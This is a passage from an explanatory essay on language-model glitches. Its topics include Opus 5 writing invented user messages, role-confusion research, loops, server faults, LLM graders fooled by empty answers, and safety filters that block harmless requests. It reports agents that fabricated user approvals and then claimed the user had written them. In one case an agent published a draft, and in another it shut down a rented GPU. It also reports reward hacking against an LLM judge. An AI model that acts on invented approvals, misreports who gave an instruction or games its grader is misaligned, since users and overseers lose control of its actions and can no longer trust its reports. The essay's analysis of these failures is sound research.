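However, the users Opus 5 invented had Claude's verbal habits, and it returned to certain themes far more often than one would expect from a model that imitates all kinds of text, so it had not turned back into its base model. The blogger asked it to complete titles such as "The Cartographer of" and used a word list drawn up beforehand to count how often the words it added suggested an absence. They did in 10 of 12 titles about a cartographer, 4 of 24 about a blacksmith and none of 24 about a cobbler. Putting the cartographer in a survey log instead of a short story made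 little difference, so the pattern doesn't come only from the conventions of literary fiction.

One LessWrong reader disagreed about the style and found the text much more human than Claude's usual writing. Anthropic hasn't released the base model behind Opus 5, so outsiders can't compare the two.

Many of the published replies concern mental illness, AI consciousness or attempts to get around Claude's rules. Nicholls received invented messages in which "Luke" had gone without sleep and was losing touch with reality. Some readers suspected that this material came from the safety part of Claude's training. Nicholls suggests the same, but points out that their saved notes were full of their research on delusions and chatbots. People also share the most disturbing replies and ignore the dull ones, as *Opus 5 Glitch Text* acknowledges, so the published examples can't show how common such replies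 were. But even one unexpected message like this, with personal details in it, could harm someone who really was in a fragile state.

### What a system prompt changes

The blogger then sent three hyphens through Anthropic's interface with different system prompts and with adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers.

| System prompt | Reasoning | Replies that were documents |
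|---|---|---|
| None | Various settings | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| None | Adaptive | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Adaptive | 1 of 12 |
| A line describing a chat with a user through a messaging interface | Not specified | 0 of 24 |

The drop to 0 of 24 is very unlikely to be chance, since even compared with the lowest result without a system prompt, 7 of 12, a gap this large would arise by luck only about once in 10,000 times. The line that worked told the model that a user was talking to it, which makes an empty message look like a mistake. "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't mention a conversation. Reasoning helped only when there was also a system prompt, presumably because the prompt led the model to consider whether the user had meant to send more.

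Nicholls and many others triggered the effect in Anthropic's own chat app, which has a long system prompt, by sending "see the below" and a dash. The blogger is therefore too optimistic in concluding that ordinary chatbots are safe and that the problem mainly affects programmers who use the model with little or no system prompt. A description of the conversation evidently stops the model from writing documents after three hyphens, but it doesn't work against every unfinished message.

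The study has other limits. One person carried it out, mostly in a single day, and Claude Opus 5, the model being studied, helped choose the tests, ran them and drafted the analysis. The blogger had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, review the findings and recalculate the statistics, and dropped two findings as a result. The blogger also published the scripts, the raw replies and a list of withdrawn claims, so others can check the counts.

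Most comparisons rest on 12 or 24 calls, and a few on four. In four calls on Bedrock, reasoning at maximum effort appeared to fix the problem, but the larger test on Anthropic's interface didn't confirm this. The study also covers several faults, including a reply that got stuck repeating "Done." and refusals to continue a harmless maintenance log.

Other people's reports confirm the basic effect but differ on how often it occurs. One LessWrong reader couldn't reproduce it at first, then corrected the dash in the prompt and got text like a base model's about 70% of the time. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's app but succeeded through the API, with both Opus 5 and a Claude Fable model. A third compared accounts with the same subscription and found that some never showed the effect.

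### Whether Anthropic fixed it

Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote the essay. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5, although the previous model, Opus 4.8, still produced it more easily. Several LessWrong readers also found that the prompt had stopped working in the app.

Anthropic may have changed the system prompt, sent some accounts to a different version of the model or retrained the model itself. The differences between accounts, and between the app and the programming interface, suggest that at least part of the explanation is outside the model. This doesn't show that Anthropic was targeting the glitch, since an unrelated update could have had the same effect. Watkins came to suspect this about the apparent repair of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in 2023.

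### Losing track of who is speaking

When people asked Opus 5 why it had written a strange reply, it consistently answered that the text had come from them. The model thus made a second error after writing something that a user might write.

In a few of the blogger's calls, both errors happened within one reply. For example, Opus 5 invented a message from a user who wanted to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and stopped the message at "Am I". It then wrote a marker that opens its hidden reasoning, noted that the user's message had been cut off, guessed the rest of the question and gave helpful advice about the dough. Markers of this kind appeared in about 1% of the replies.

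*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that always identifies who wrote a message. The model finds the last start marker and uses the role after it, such as "user" or "tool" (a program whose output the model receives). Typed text can't produce a start marker, because the tokenizer turns any imitation into ordinary tokens. A two-layer transformer is enough for this method.

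Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to identify the speaker by reading the markers. In normal conversations, the wording also indicates the speaker, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools. A model that judges by wording differs from one that reads the markers only when the two conflict. They rarely conflict in training, so training does little to push the model towards the more reliable method.

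Edelman and colleagues created such conflicts by joining several real messages into one. They then picked a short passage and asked the model whether the message containing it came from a tool. Many models answered according to the passage's wording. GPT-5.4 made this mistake more often than it treated imitation markers as real, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made it but often treated the imitations as real.

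The researchers also trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations to see what it attended to. After training on correctly marked conversations, it attended almost entirely to nearby words and ignored the markers. Further training against misleading wording made it look for role labels instead, but it didn't learn to distinguish real markers from imitations. Qwen3.5-27B, a large model, showed the same limitation when they trained it against one kind of misleading cue and tested it on the other.

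Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same habit inside a model. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for each role, and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a harmless conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b and measured how strongly the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning:

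| Markers in the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning is the model's own |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| The whole conversation marked as the user's | 85% |

Removing the markers, or replacing them with the wrong ones, made almost no difference. The wording of the reasoning alone produced the internal pattern that the right marker produces. These results come from one short conversation in a fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues found that wording also had more effect than markers in other models when they put user-style text inside a tool's output.

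Outsiders can't run this test on Claude. If Claude has the same tendency, that would explain why Opus 5 attributed its own text to the user, since the text was written the way users write. It would also help explain the effect of system prompts, because a sentence about a user contains wording that suggests a person in a chat, unlike a lone divider.

### Agents that answer their own questions

In a chat, an invented user message usually wastes some of the reader's time and perhaps frightens them, but an agent can act on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files, run commands and publish websites, and it often asks the user before taking an important step.

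*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes a case from January in which Dwyer asked Claude Code to list the five worst typos in a draft article. It listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about it, Claude replied that Dwyer had sent the instruction. In another case, it asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, wrote a thank-you as if it were the user, and stopped.

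In April, the LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reported similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its author and a colleague had left Claude Code to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in it, for example by changing how it monitored the run.

A reader of the post described a case from late March. Claude had asked whether to save its changes and update a file of project notes. A background experiment then finished, and the next message in the transcript contained approval for both steps and a new default setting for the project. The user interrupted and said they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed to disregard the message and reported that it had made no changes.

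The timing suggests how such messages arise. After a question to the user, the most likely next text is the user's answer. If an automatic notice arrives instead, the model has to write something while the question is still open, and it is more likely than usual to write the user's answer itself. Once "yes, please commit" is in the transcript, it looks like a real approval.

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software around the model, for labelling Claude's internal reasoning as the user's words. He became less sure after people reported the problem in other programs, including ChatGPT, often in conversations close to the maximum length. The messages also contain thanks, small talk and polite requests, which don't read like internal reasoning, so the model more likely wrote them as the user's part.

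Faulty software can still set off the error. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a reply confirmed two bugs in the code editor Cursor. The editor sometimes sent the model a false notice that its last response had been interrupted, with an instruction to continue. The model also copied labels such as "Human:" from the prompt into its output, where they looked like new messages from the user. Together the bugs caused a loop that kept using up tokens.

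Agents are more exposed than chatbots to this kind of confusion because their transcripts are long and contain many messages that no person wrote, such as command results, notices and reports from other agents. Agents may also run for hours with nobody reading the transcript. An invented approval is especially serious because asking the user is often the last safeguard before an action that is hard to undo. Dwyer mentions a Reddit user whose agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down an expensive rented processor, and then claimed the user had given it.

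One LessWrong reader worried that a model could learn to invent permission for things it already tends to do, such as skipping a test. It would then appear to follow instructions while getting around them. The published cases don't show this pattern, since some invented messages approved an action and others told the agent to stop, as in the search for flights. But a few anecdotes can't rule it out, and people are more likely to notice an invented approval when it causes damage.

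The software around an agent tracks which text came from the keyboard, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. Anthropic has changed Claude Code so that notices about background tasks state that no human has replied, and so that scheduled tasks can no longer approve a pending action. The limit on approvals works whatever the model writes, but the notices still depend on the model reading them correctly.

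Edelman and colleagues propose another check, which compares the true source of each passage with the source suggested by the model's internal activity. They trained their detector only to tell tool output from other text, using artificial conversations made of random tokens, so developers would have to adapt it to catch a model that mistakes its own words for the user's. Such a detector could help in cases that approval rules don't cover. For example, an agent that can already choose how often to check a training run doesn't need approval to change the schedule, so an approval rule wouldn't stop it from following an invented request to change it.

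## Loops, garbled output and server faults

A model writes its reply one token at a time and can't take a token back, so a wrong choice becomes part of the text it has to continue. In September 2025, many people saw this when they asked chatbots for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. Instead of saying so, GPT-5 and other models produced a horse, tropical fish or dolphin emoji, said it was wrong, and tried again, often several times.

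### The seahorse emoji

SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces interest in the seahorse emoji to a post about ChatGPT on 6 September. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse, though many people are sure they remember one. *Long time no sea* (2026) reports that the closest thing to a real one found so far is in the manual of a Japanese word processor from 1988.

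The best-known explanation of the models' behaviour comes from the AI researcher Theia Vogel, in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output step to the numbers in each middle layer to give a rough picture of what the model would write if it stopped there. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes the result as the late layers combining "seahorse" with "emoji". This kind of combination leads to the right output when the animal has an emoji, but there is no seahorse emoji, so the output step produces something else.

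In a made-up example, each vector has three numbers, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The last layer produces h = (2, 1, 2). As before, a token's score is the dot product of h and that token's output vector.

| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 57.6% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 21.2% |
| The word " seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 21.2% |

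A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have the highest score, 5. Without it, the fish has the highest score, and nothing in the calculation marks the fish as a substitute. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang.

Many tokenizers split an emoji into several tokens, but this doesn't help a model write a seahorse emoji, because none exists. In UTF-8, the horse face is F0 9F 90 B4 and the tropical fish is F0 9F 90 A0. A model that writes emoji in pieces can produce the three bytes these share before its output specifies an animal, but no fourth byte will make a seahorse.

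Once the fish emoji is in the text, the model reads it like any other token. After "here is the seahorse emoji" and a fish, the most likely continuation is a correction, followed by another attempt. Each attempt starts from much the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", so it fails again, although the earlier wrong answers may change which emoji comes next.

Spicker argues that this isn't ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge is correct and only its vocabulary is incomplete. That seems only half right. A vocabulary with a token for each byte can spell any emoji in Unicode, but Unicode has no seahorse emoji and rejected a proposal for one in 2018, so a model that offers to show one has its facts wrong. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up the mistake from people, or may have assumed that a seahorse emoji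 exists because so many other sea animals have one.

Better knowledge seems to help. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both answered that there is no official seahorse emoji. But they were voting on whether it exists, which is easier than responding to someone who assumes it does.

The seahorse emoji question meets the first two conditions for an accidental trigger, since the user asks in good faith and "there isn't one" would satisfy everyone. It probably doesn't meet the third, because no small change of wording is known to prevent the failure reliably. The failure looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge that the output step makes worse.

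### How a loop feeds itself

The seahorse replies vary, but in a simpler kind of loop the model repeats the same word or phrase, sometimes until it reaches the length limit.

Such loops are a form of feedback. Models learn to continue patterns because, in real documents, a line that has appeared three times in a row often appears a fourth time. When a model happens to repeat itself, each repetition makes the next one more probable.

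Suppose a model has a 50% chance of moving on after its first repeat. If the chance stayed at 50%, only about one loop in a thousand would survive ten rounds. If every repeat instead halves the chance of moving on, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, the share of loops that never end is

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.125) × … ≈ 0.29

The figures are invented, but they show why a loop that gets past its first few rounds can run for thousands of tokens.

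According to *When More Becomes Less* (2026), researchers have studied these loops since at least 2020, mainly in software that always looks for the most probable text. At temperature zero, no random draw can break the pattern, so once the repeat is ranked most probable, the loop lasts until the growing text changes the ranking.

A higher temperature doesn't always fix the problem, though. In *Gemini Flash(thinking)/Pro end with meaningless character when temperature is 0*, Long_Peng reported an answer of more than 61,000 tokens from Gemini Flash that ended in a long stretch of blank space. A forum reply blamed the temperature setting, but Long_Peng had also seen Gemini 2.5 Pro produce meaningless characters at temperature 1, while checking outputs for them.

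Few studies report how often loops happen. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) reports rates for one task, in which models were given an image of handwriting and corrected another program's rough transcript of it. An output counted as a loop if a phrase of two to four words occurred at least three times. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped in 3.37% of its outputs, or about 83 of 2,465, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.42%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never looped, although each occasionally returned nothing. The two Qwen models are much smaller than most commercial models and ran on different software, so these rates don't show which of those differences matters.

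### "Done."

A run of Claude Opus 5 from Austin's Nerdy Things' tests of unfinished messages shows a loop in unusual detail. The blogger had turned reasoning off, but the reply opened with a tag for hidden reasoning, followed by visible reasoning. This reasoning correctly concluded that the message was empty and that the model should ask what the user wanted. By character 1,488, it included a suitable two-sentence reply and had approved it.

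The model then wrote nearly 4,000 characters announcing that it had finished. Of the 262 lines that weren't blank, 195 had fewer than 12 characters. "Done." appeared 27 times, "Final." 23 times, "Answer." 22 times and "End." 19 times. At character 5,333, it wrote that it was clearly stuck in a loop, then gave the reply it had drafted at the start.

Only the stop token ends a reply, so the model can write "Done." and keep going. After a column of one-word lines, another one-word line had apparently become more probable than the stop token. The words varied, so the model wasn't copying a fixed string, but the pattern of short announcements could still reinforce itself. The model left the loop after writing a sentence about being stuck, which made a return to the answer a natural continuation, much as the remark "that's a fish" makes another attempt natural in the seahorse replies. This is a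 single run, however, and nobody knows why that sentence appeared when it did.

### Loops that users report

Users have described loops in several other recent models. Their posts show that the problem still occurs in commercial products, but not how often.

*"are" you chewing my tokens?* is a programmer's report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 1,000 tokens of "are" in its reasoning during a long session in the Cursor coding tool. A member of Cursor's staff called it a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's Codex. The recommended remedy was to stop the request and run it again.

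The forum thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* covers two different problems. In some cases, an agent kept repeating the same failed action. Google's staff attributed this to errors the agent was trying to fix by itself. In another case, a programmer calling Gemini 3 Flash directly got output that repeated "end.end.end" until the tokens ran out.

That programmer blamed a required output format. Software can enforce a format by forbidding every token that would break it, which may include the stop token while the structure is incomplete. The model then has to keep writing even where it would otherwise have stopped. The loops ended when the programmer stopped enforcing the format and asked for it in the instructions instead. This explanation is plausible for that case, but other people in the thread had loops in products where they hadn't set any format.

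The failure reported in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, looks most like an accidental trigger. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, users of NVIDIA's hosting service describe reasoning that broke off into endless exclamation marks. One user found that the question "Well can you tell me how openAI's chatgpt works" set it off. The same question got a proper answer when written with normal punctuation and capitals, or even with just one more letter capitalised.

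The same user reported that a frequency penalty fixed it. This setting lowers a token's score each time the token appears:

z_i′ = z_i − α c_i

Here c_i is how often token i has occurred so far and α is the penalty strength. With α = 0.4, twenty exclamation marks lower the logit of the next one by 8, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely relative to a token that hasn't appeared. At this setting, the user got four coherent replies out of five, compared with two out of five at 0.2.

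But a penalty on repeats can't easily explain the repair. The broken reasoning was the word "The" followed by exclamation marks. The count of earlier exclamation marks should have been zero when the first one was chosen, so the penalty would not have changed its score. Yet the repaired reasoning continued normally after "The". The improvement may have been luck, since another user found that the penalty only delayed the loop. Or switching the penalty on may have made the server choose tokens with a different part of its software, which would point to a fault in that software.

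The exclamation mark is a possible clue. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "!" is the first entry, with ID 0, and a program that picks the highest score may return the first entry if the scores are invalid numbers. Kimi's vocabulary may be in a different order, and nobody in the thread checked. One user also saw a similar loop on another company's service, but with the letter S.

### When the user asks for repetition

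Models can also stop repeating when the user wants them to continue. When asked to repeat one word many times, some models start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks.

In a transformer, the attention weights at each position add up to 1, so a position has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. Models learn to put much of this spare attention on the first token, which becomes the sink. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron further on responds to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's activations. Later layers then attend strongly to that token.

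The trouble is in how the model recognises the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer returns v, the vector that the layer computes from that token alone. Now suppose that k other tokens come first and the same token then repeats n times. If every token gets equal attention, the layer returns

(v₁ + … + v_k + n v) / (k + n)

With five tokens before the repeats, v makes up half of this average after five repeats and 99% after 495. As n grows, the average approaches v, which is exactly what the first token produces. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version of this result that allows for unequal attention and for the way models encode position.

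They also checked it on Llama 2. After 500 repeats of words such as "cat" or "the", the output of the first attention layer was close to its output for the word alone. The repeated tokens had the same large activations as the first token and received the same heavy attention. Switching off the neurons responsible reduced the activations for both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same mechanism produces them. They found similar patterns in Llama 3 and Mistral, and report a correction that fixes the failure without making the models worse at other tasks.

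*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) had already described the extreme case, in which the whole input is one repeated token. All positions then have the same activations, so the attention that normally goes to the first token spreads over every copy.

This work explains how a long repetition can derail a model, but it doesn't explain why a model starts to repeat itself. It might also explain how some loops end, since hundreds of copies of "are" should disturb the attention sink in the same way. However, Yona and colleagues studied repeated text they supplied, and nobody has shown that their mechanism ends loops that begin by accident.

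### When the server is at fault

The failures described so far came, or could have come, from the model's own probabilities. The software that runs the model can also corrupt the calculation, which looks much the same to the user.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. OpenAI explained in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) that an update had introduced a bug in the step that picks the token IDs. Some of the small programs that do the arithmetic gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics processors, so the model picked slightly wrong IDs. Neighbouring IDs often stand for unrelated words, so a small error can turn a sentence into gibberish. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of announcing an investigation and reported ChatGPT back to normal about seven and a half hours later.

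The faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped:

| Fault | Effect | Period | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Servers configured for very long inputs received short ones, and gave worse replies | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Mostly Anthropic's own service, rarely on Amazon's and Google's |
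| Corrupted output | Unlikely tokens got high probabilities, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic's own service only |
| Faulty token selection | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service only |

A setting on Anthropic's servers caused a Thai greeting to appear in the middle of an English answer. This looks just like a failure caused by a glitch token, so an investigator who knew only about embeddings would have searched the prompt for a rare string.

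The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user might get several bad replies in a row. If that user then reworded the question in a new chat and reached an unaffected server, the new wording would seem to have solved the problem.

The fault in token selection began with an earlier one that Anthropic noticed in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Two parts of the program worked at different levels of precision and could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a bug that made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for some batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed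 on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's usual tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. A low rate of corruption can therefore go unnoticed.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had a similar symptom with a less certain cause. On 22 September 2025, DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus, and promised less mixing of Chinese and English and "no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). In the model card, DeepSeek claimed only to have reduced "occasional abnormal characters". The update came as a new set of weights, which suggests that the fault was at least partly in the model. But DeepSeek didn't explain the cause, and it could have changed its serving software at the same time.

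Sometimes the model's answer is fine but the interface displays text that it should have hidden. In 2026, the blog noperator.dev reported that Claude's research feature gave strange titles to a project on the causes of the First World War. In about 5–10% of attempts, the title continued into broken formatting codes or unrelated material, such as a request for Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. The blogger feared that these were other people's prompts. Anthropic replied that the page was displaying internal instructions to the model, including example requests written by its staff. This explains where the text came from but not why it varied between attempts, so the step that writes the title may also have contributed.

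Companies that host other developers' models can introduce errors of their own. In *DeepSeek API usage reports extremely inflated token counts*, a user of NVIDIA's service found raw tool-call markers in DeepSeek's replies. The service also counted about 879,000 tokens in an input of some 21,000 characters, or roughly 40 tokens per character. No tokenizer in normal use does that, so the hosting software is the more likely cause of at least the inflated count.

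### Separating triggers from server faults

To tell a trigger from a server fault, an investigator can change the serving system while keeping the input fixed, then keep the system fixed and make a small edit to the input that preserves its meaning.

| Same input, different system | Edited input, same system | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Still fails | Works | The input triggers a failure in the model |
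| Works | Still fails | The original system is faulty |
| Works | Works | The failure needs both, or was chance |
| Still fails | Still fails | The model can't do the task, or both systems share a fault |

Opus 5's response to three hyphens fits the first row because it appeared on two companies' systems and disappeared when the message had only two hyphens.

A user of NVIDIA's service reported part of this test in *Critical UTF-8 Corruption Issue (Replacement Character �)*. The model Inkling wrote Chinese passages of about 1,500 characters in which occasional characters were replaced by the symbol for unreadable text. The same prompt and settings produced clean text on Inkling's direct service, and other models on NVIDIA's service wrote clean Chinese. The user suspected, among other things, that the software was splitting the bytes that make up a character. If a program tries to display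 some of those bytes before the rest arrive, it shows the error symbol. The comparison makes a fault in NVIDIA's setup for Inkling likely, but the user didn't say how many clean replies the direct service had produced.

The number of attempts matters when a failure is rare. If a fault affects 5% of replies, 20 attempts will miss it about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. This makes the cause of Kimi's loops hard to establish. The edited question worked, which suggests that something in the original triggered the loops, but most people tried only a few times and the loops came and went, so the edit may have worked by chance. Users also saw loops on more than one service, which suggests that the model is at fault, but the services may share software.

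The two systems also have to run the same model. A hosting company may compress the weights to save memory or add its own system prompt, and either could change the result without changing the model's name. It helps to start a new conversation for every attempt, in case follow-ups go to the same server. It also helps to alternate between the systems, so that a busy hour or a software update doesn't affect only one of them.

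With an open model, researchers can also run the same weights on their own machine, with the same token IDs and a fixed order of arithmetic. Users of a closed model have to rely on the provider to do this, and even then the results may be inconclusive. Anthropic suspected that the faulty token selection had also affected Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change, even though it couldn't reproduce the fault in that model.

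## Graders and safety filters that misfire on harmless text

AI companies use other models to judge the text their language models receive and produce. During training, graders score the model's answers. After release, safety filters decide which requests and replies to block. Both are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "correct" and "incorrect" or "safe" and "harmful", and they have accidental triggers too.

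### A grader that accepted empty answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the answers are too varied for a simple program to check, developers often use a second language model as the grader. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. It replies YES if the two answers agree, for a reward of 1, and NO otherwise, for a reward of 0.

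*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was grading the model's answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the grader kept marking them correct.

Training exposed the flaw without anyone attacking the grader, because empty answers received high rewards. In a later test, this grader accepted "Thought process:" alone as an answer to 67% of questions. If the model's real attempts were right half the time (an invented figure) and the grader judged those correctly, a real attempt would receive an average reward of 0.5 and the opening alone would receive 0.67. Each training step would then make the model more likely to write only the opening. The model could easily have done this by chance at first, since many full solutions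 begin with such a phrase and it only had to stop early.

The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten answers that had no content. The table shows how often some of these graders accepted the answers on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Grader | ":" | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
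| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Even the low rates matter in training. A safety filter that misclassifies a rare string fails only when someone happens to send that string. But reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of whatever the grader scores too highly, so an answer that triggers a rare grading error can become the model's usual one.

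To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples for graders and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence, typically just a statement of what the solution would do, and labelled it NO. They then trained two Qwen models on the original set plus these new examples. The smaller model accepted none of the ten empty answers on the questions in the table, though none of the ten had appeared among the new examples. It still agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

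### How many harmless conversations a filter stops

Safety filters more often make the opposite mistake and reject text they should accept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a small classifier that examines the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar design.

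Checking twice reduces false alarms. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests and the language model wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the filter would block only 0.1% of harmless requests. But it would also miss more harmful ones. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful requests it checked, the two together would catch about 90%.

Even a very low false-alarm rate stops many harmless requests when almost all requests are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of earlier Anthropic filters on 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those may have been harmful, but suppose that 0.38% is the false-alarm rate f, and that the filters catch a share t = 95% of harmful conversations. If a share b of all conversations is harmful, then

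harmless share of blocked conversations = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

For a million conversations, this gives:

| Harmful conversations | Harmful ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Harmless share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 3,762 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 3,796 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 3,800 | 98% |

As harmful conversations become rarer, the filter still blocks about the same number of harmless ones, so false alarms come to make up nearly all of what it blocks. In the last row, the false-alarm rate would have to be 40 times lower, just under 0.01%, for half of the blocked conversations to be harmful.

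### Claude Fable 5 and "hello"

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that when one of these filters triggers in the company's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Programmers who use the model directly get a refusal unless they set up a similar fallback. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that harmless work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the filters.

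Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation. Famulare reported that a filter in the programming tool Claude Code triggered on the first message of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Claude Code then switched to Opus 4.8 rather than refusing to reply.

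Something other than the word "hello" probably triggered the filter. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, summarises Famulare's own analysis. Claude Code sends a system prompt, descriptions of its tools and the names of connected data sources with every message. One of Famulare's sources was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections", which a biology filter could have flagged as a sign of risky research. This would explain why the filter triggered repeatedly for Famulare but not for everyone who says hello. Disconnecting that source and sending "hello!" again would test this directly, but neither account mentions such a test. If Famulare is right, users can trigger a filter with text that they never typed and don't see.

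Anthropic had warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many were false. It also counts sessions instead of requests. If each session contained 20 requests and the alarms were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The figure is also an average over all users, so it can be accurate even though almost all of Famulare's sessions set off a filter. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals but got no immediate answer.

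The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fable 5's safety filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in chemistry and 8 in medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filters blocked nothing in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. All the questions went through Claude Code with the same instructions, so the differences between subjects in this test came from the questions themselves.

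The test's claim that the filters blocked school biology more often than virology is less certain. With 15 questions per subject, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The filters may also have changed since. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model one day but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

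*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other subjects while the company worked on a more precise filter. In August, Anthropic introduced a retrained filter that passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's own tests.

### "Maintenance Log 447"

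The blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things came across a refusal while testing how Opus 5 continues unfinished messages. Nobody has offered a similar explanation for it. The blogger sent the model headings that broke off after "of", such as "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", varied the wording, and ran each version 12 times through Anthropic's API.

| Heading | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of | 12 of 12 |
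| Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads | 7 of 12 |
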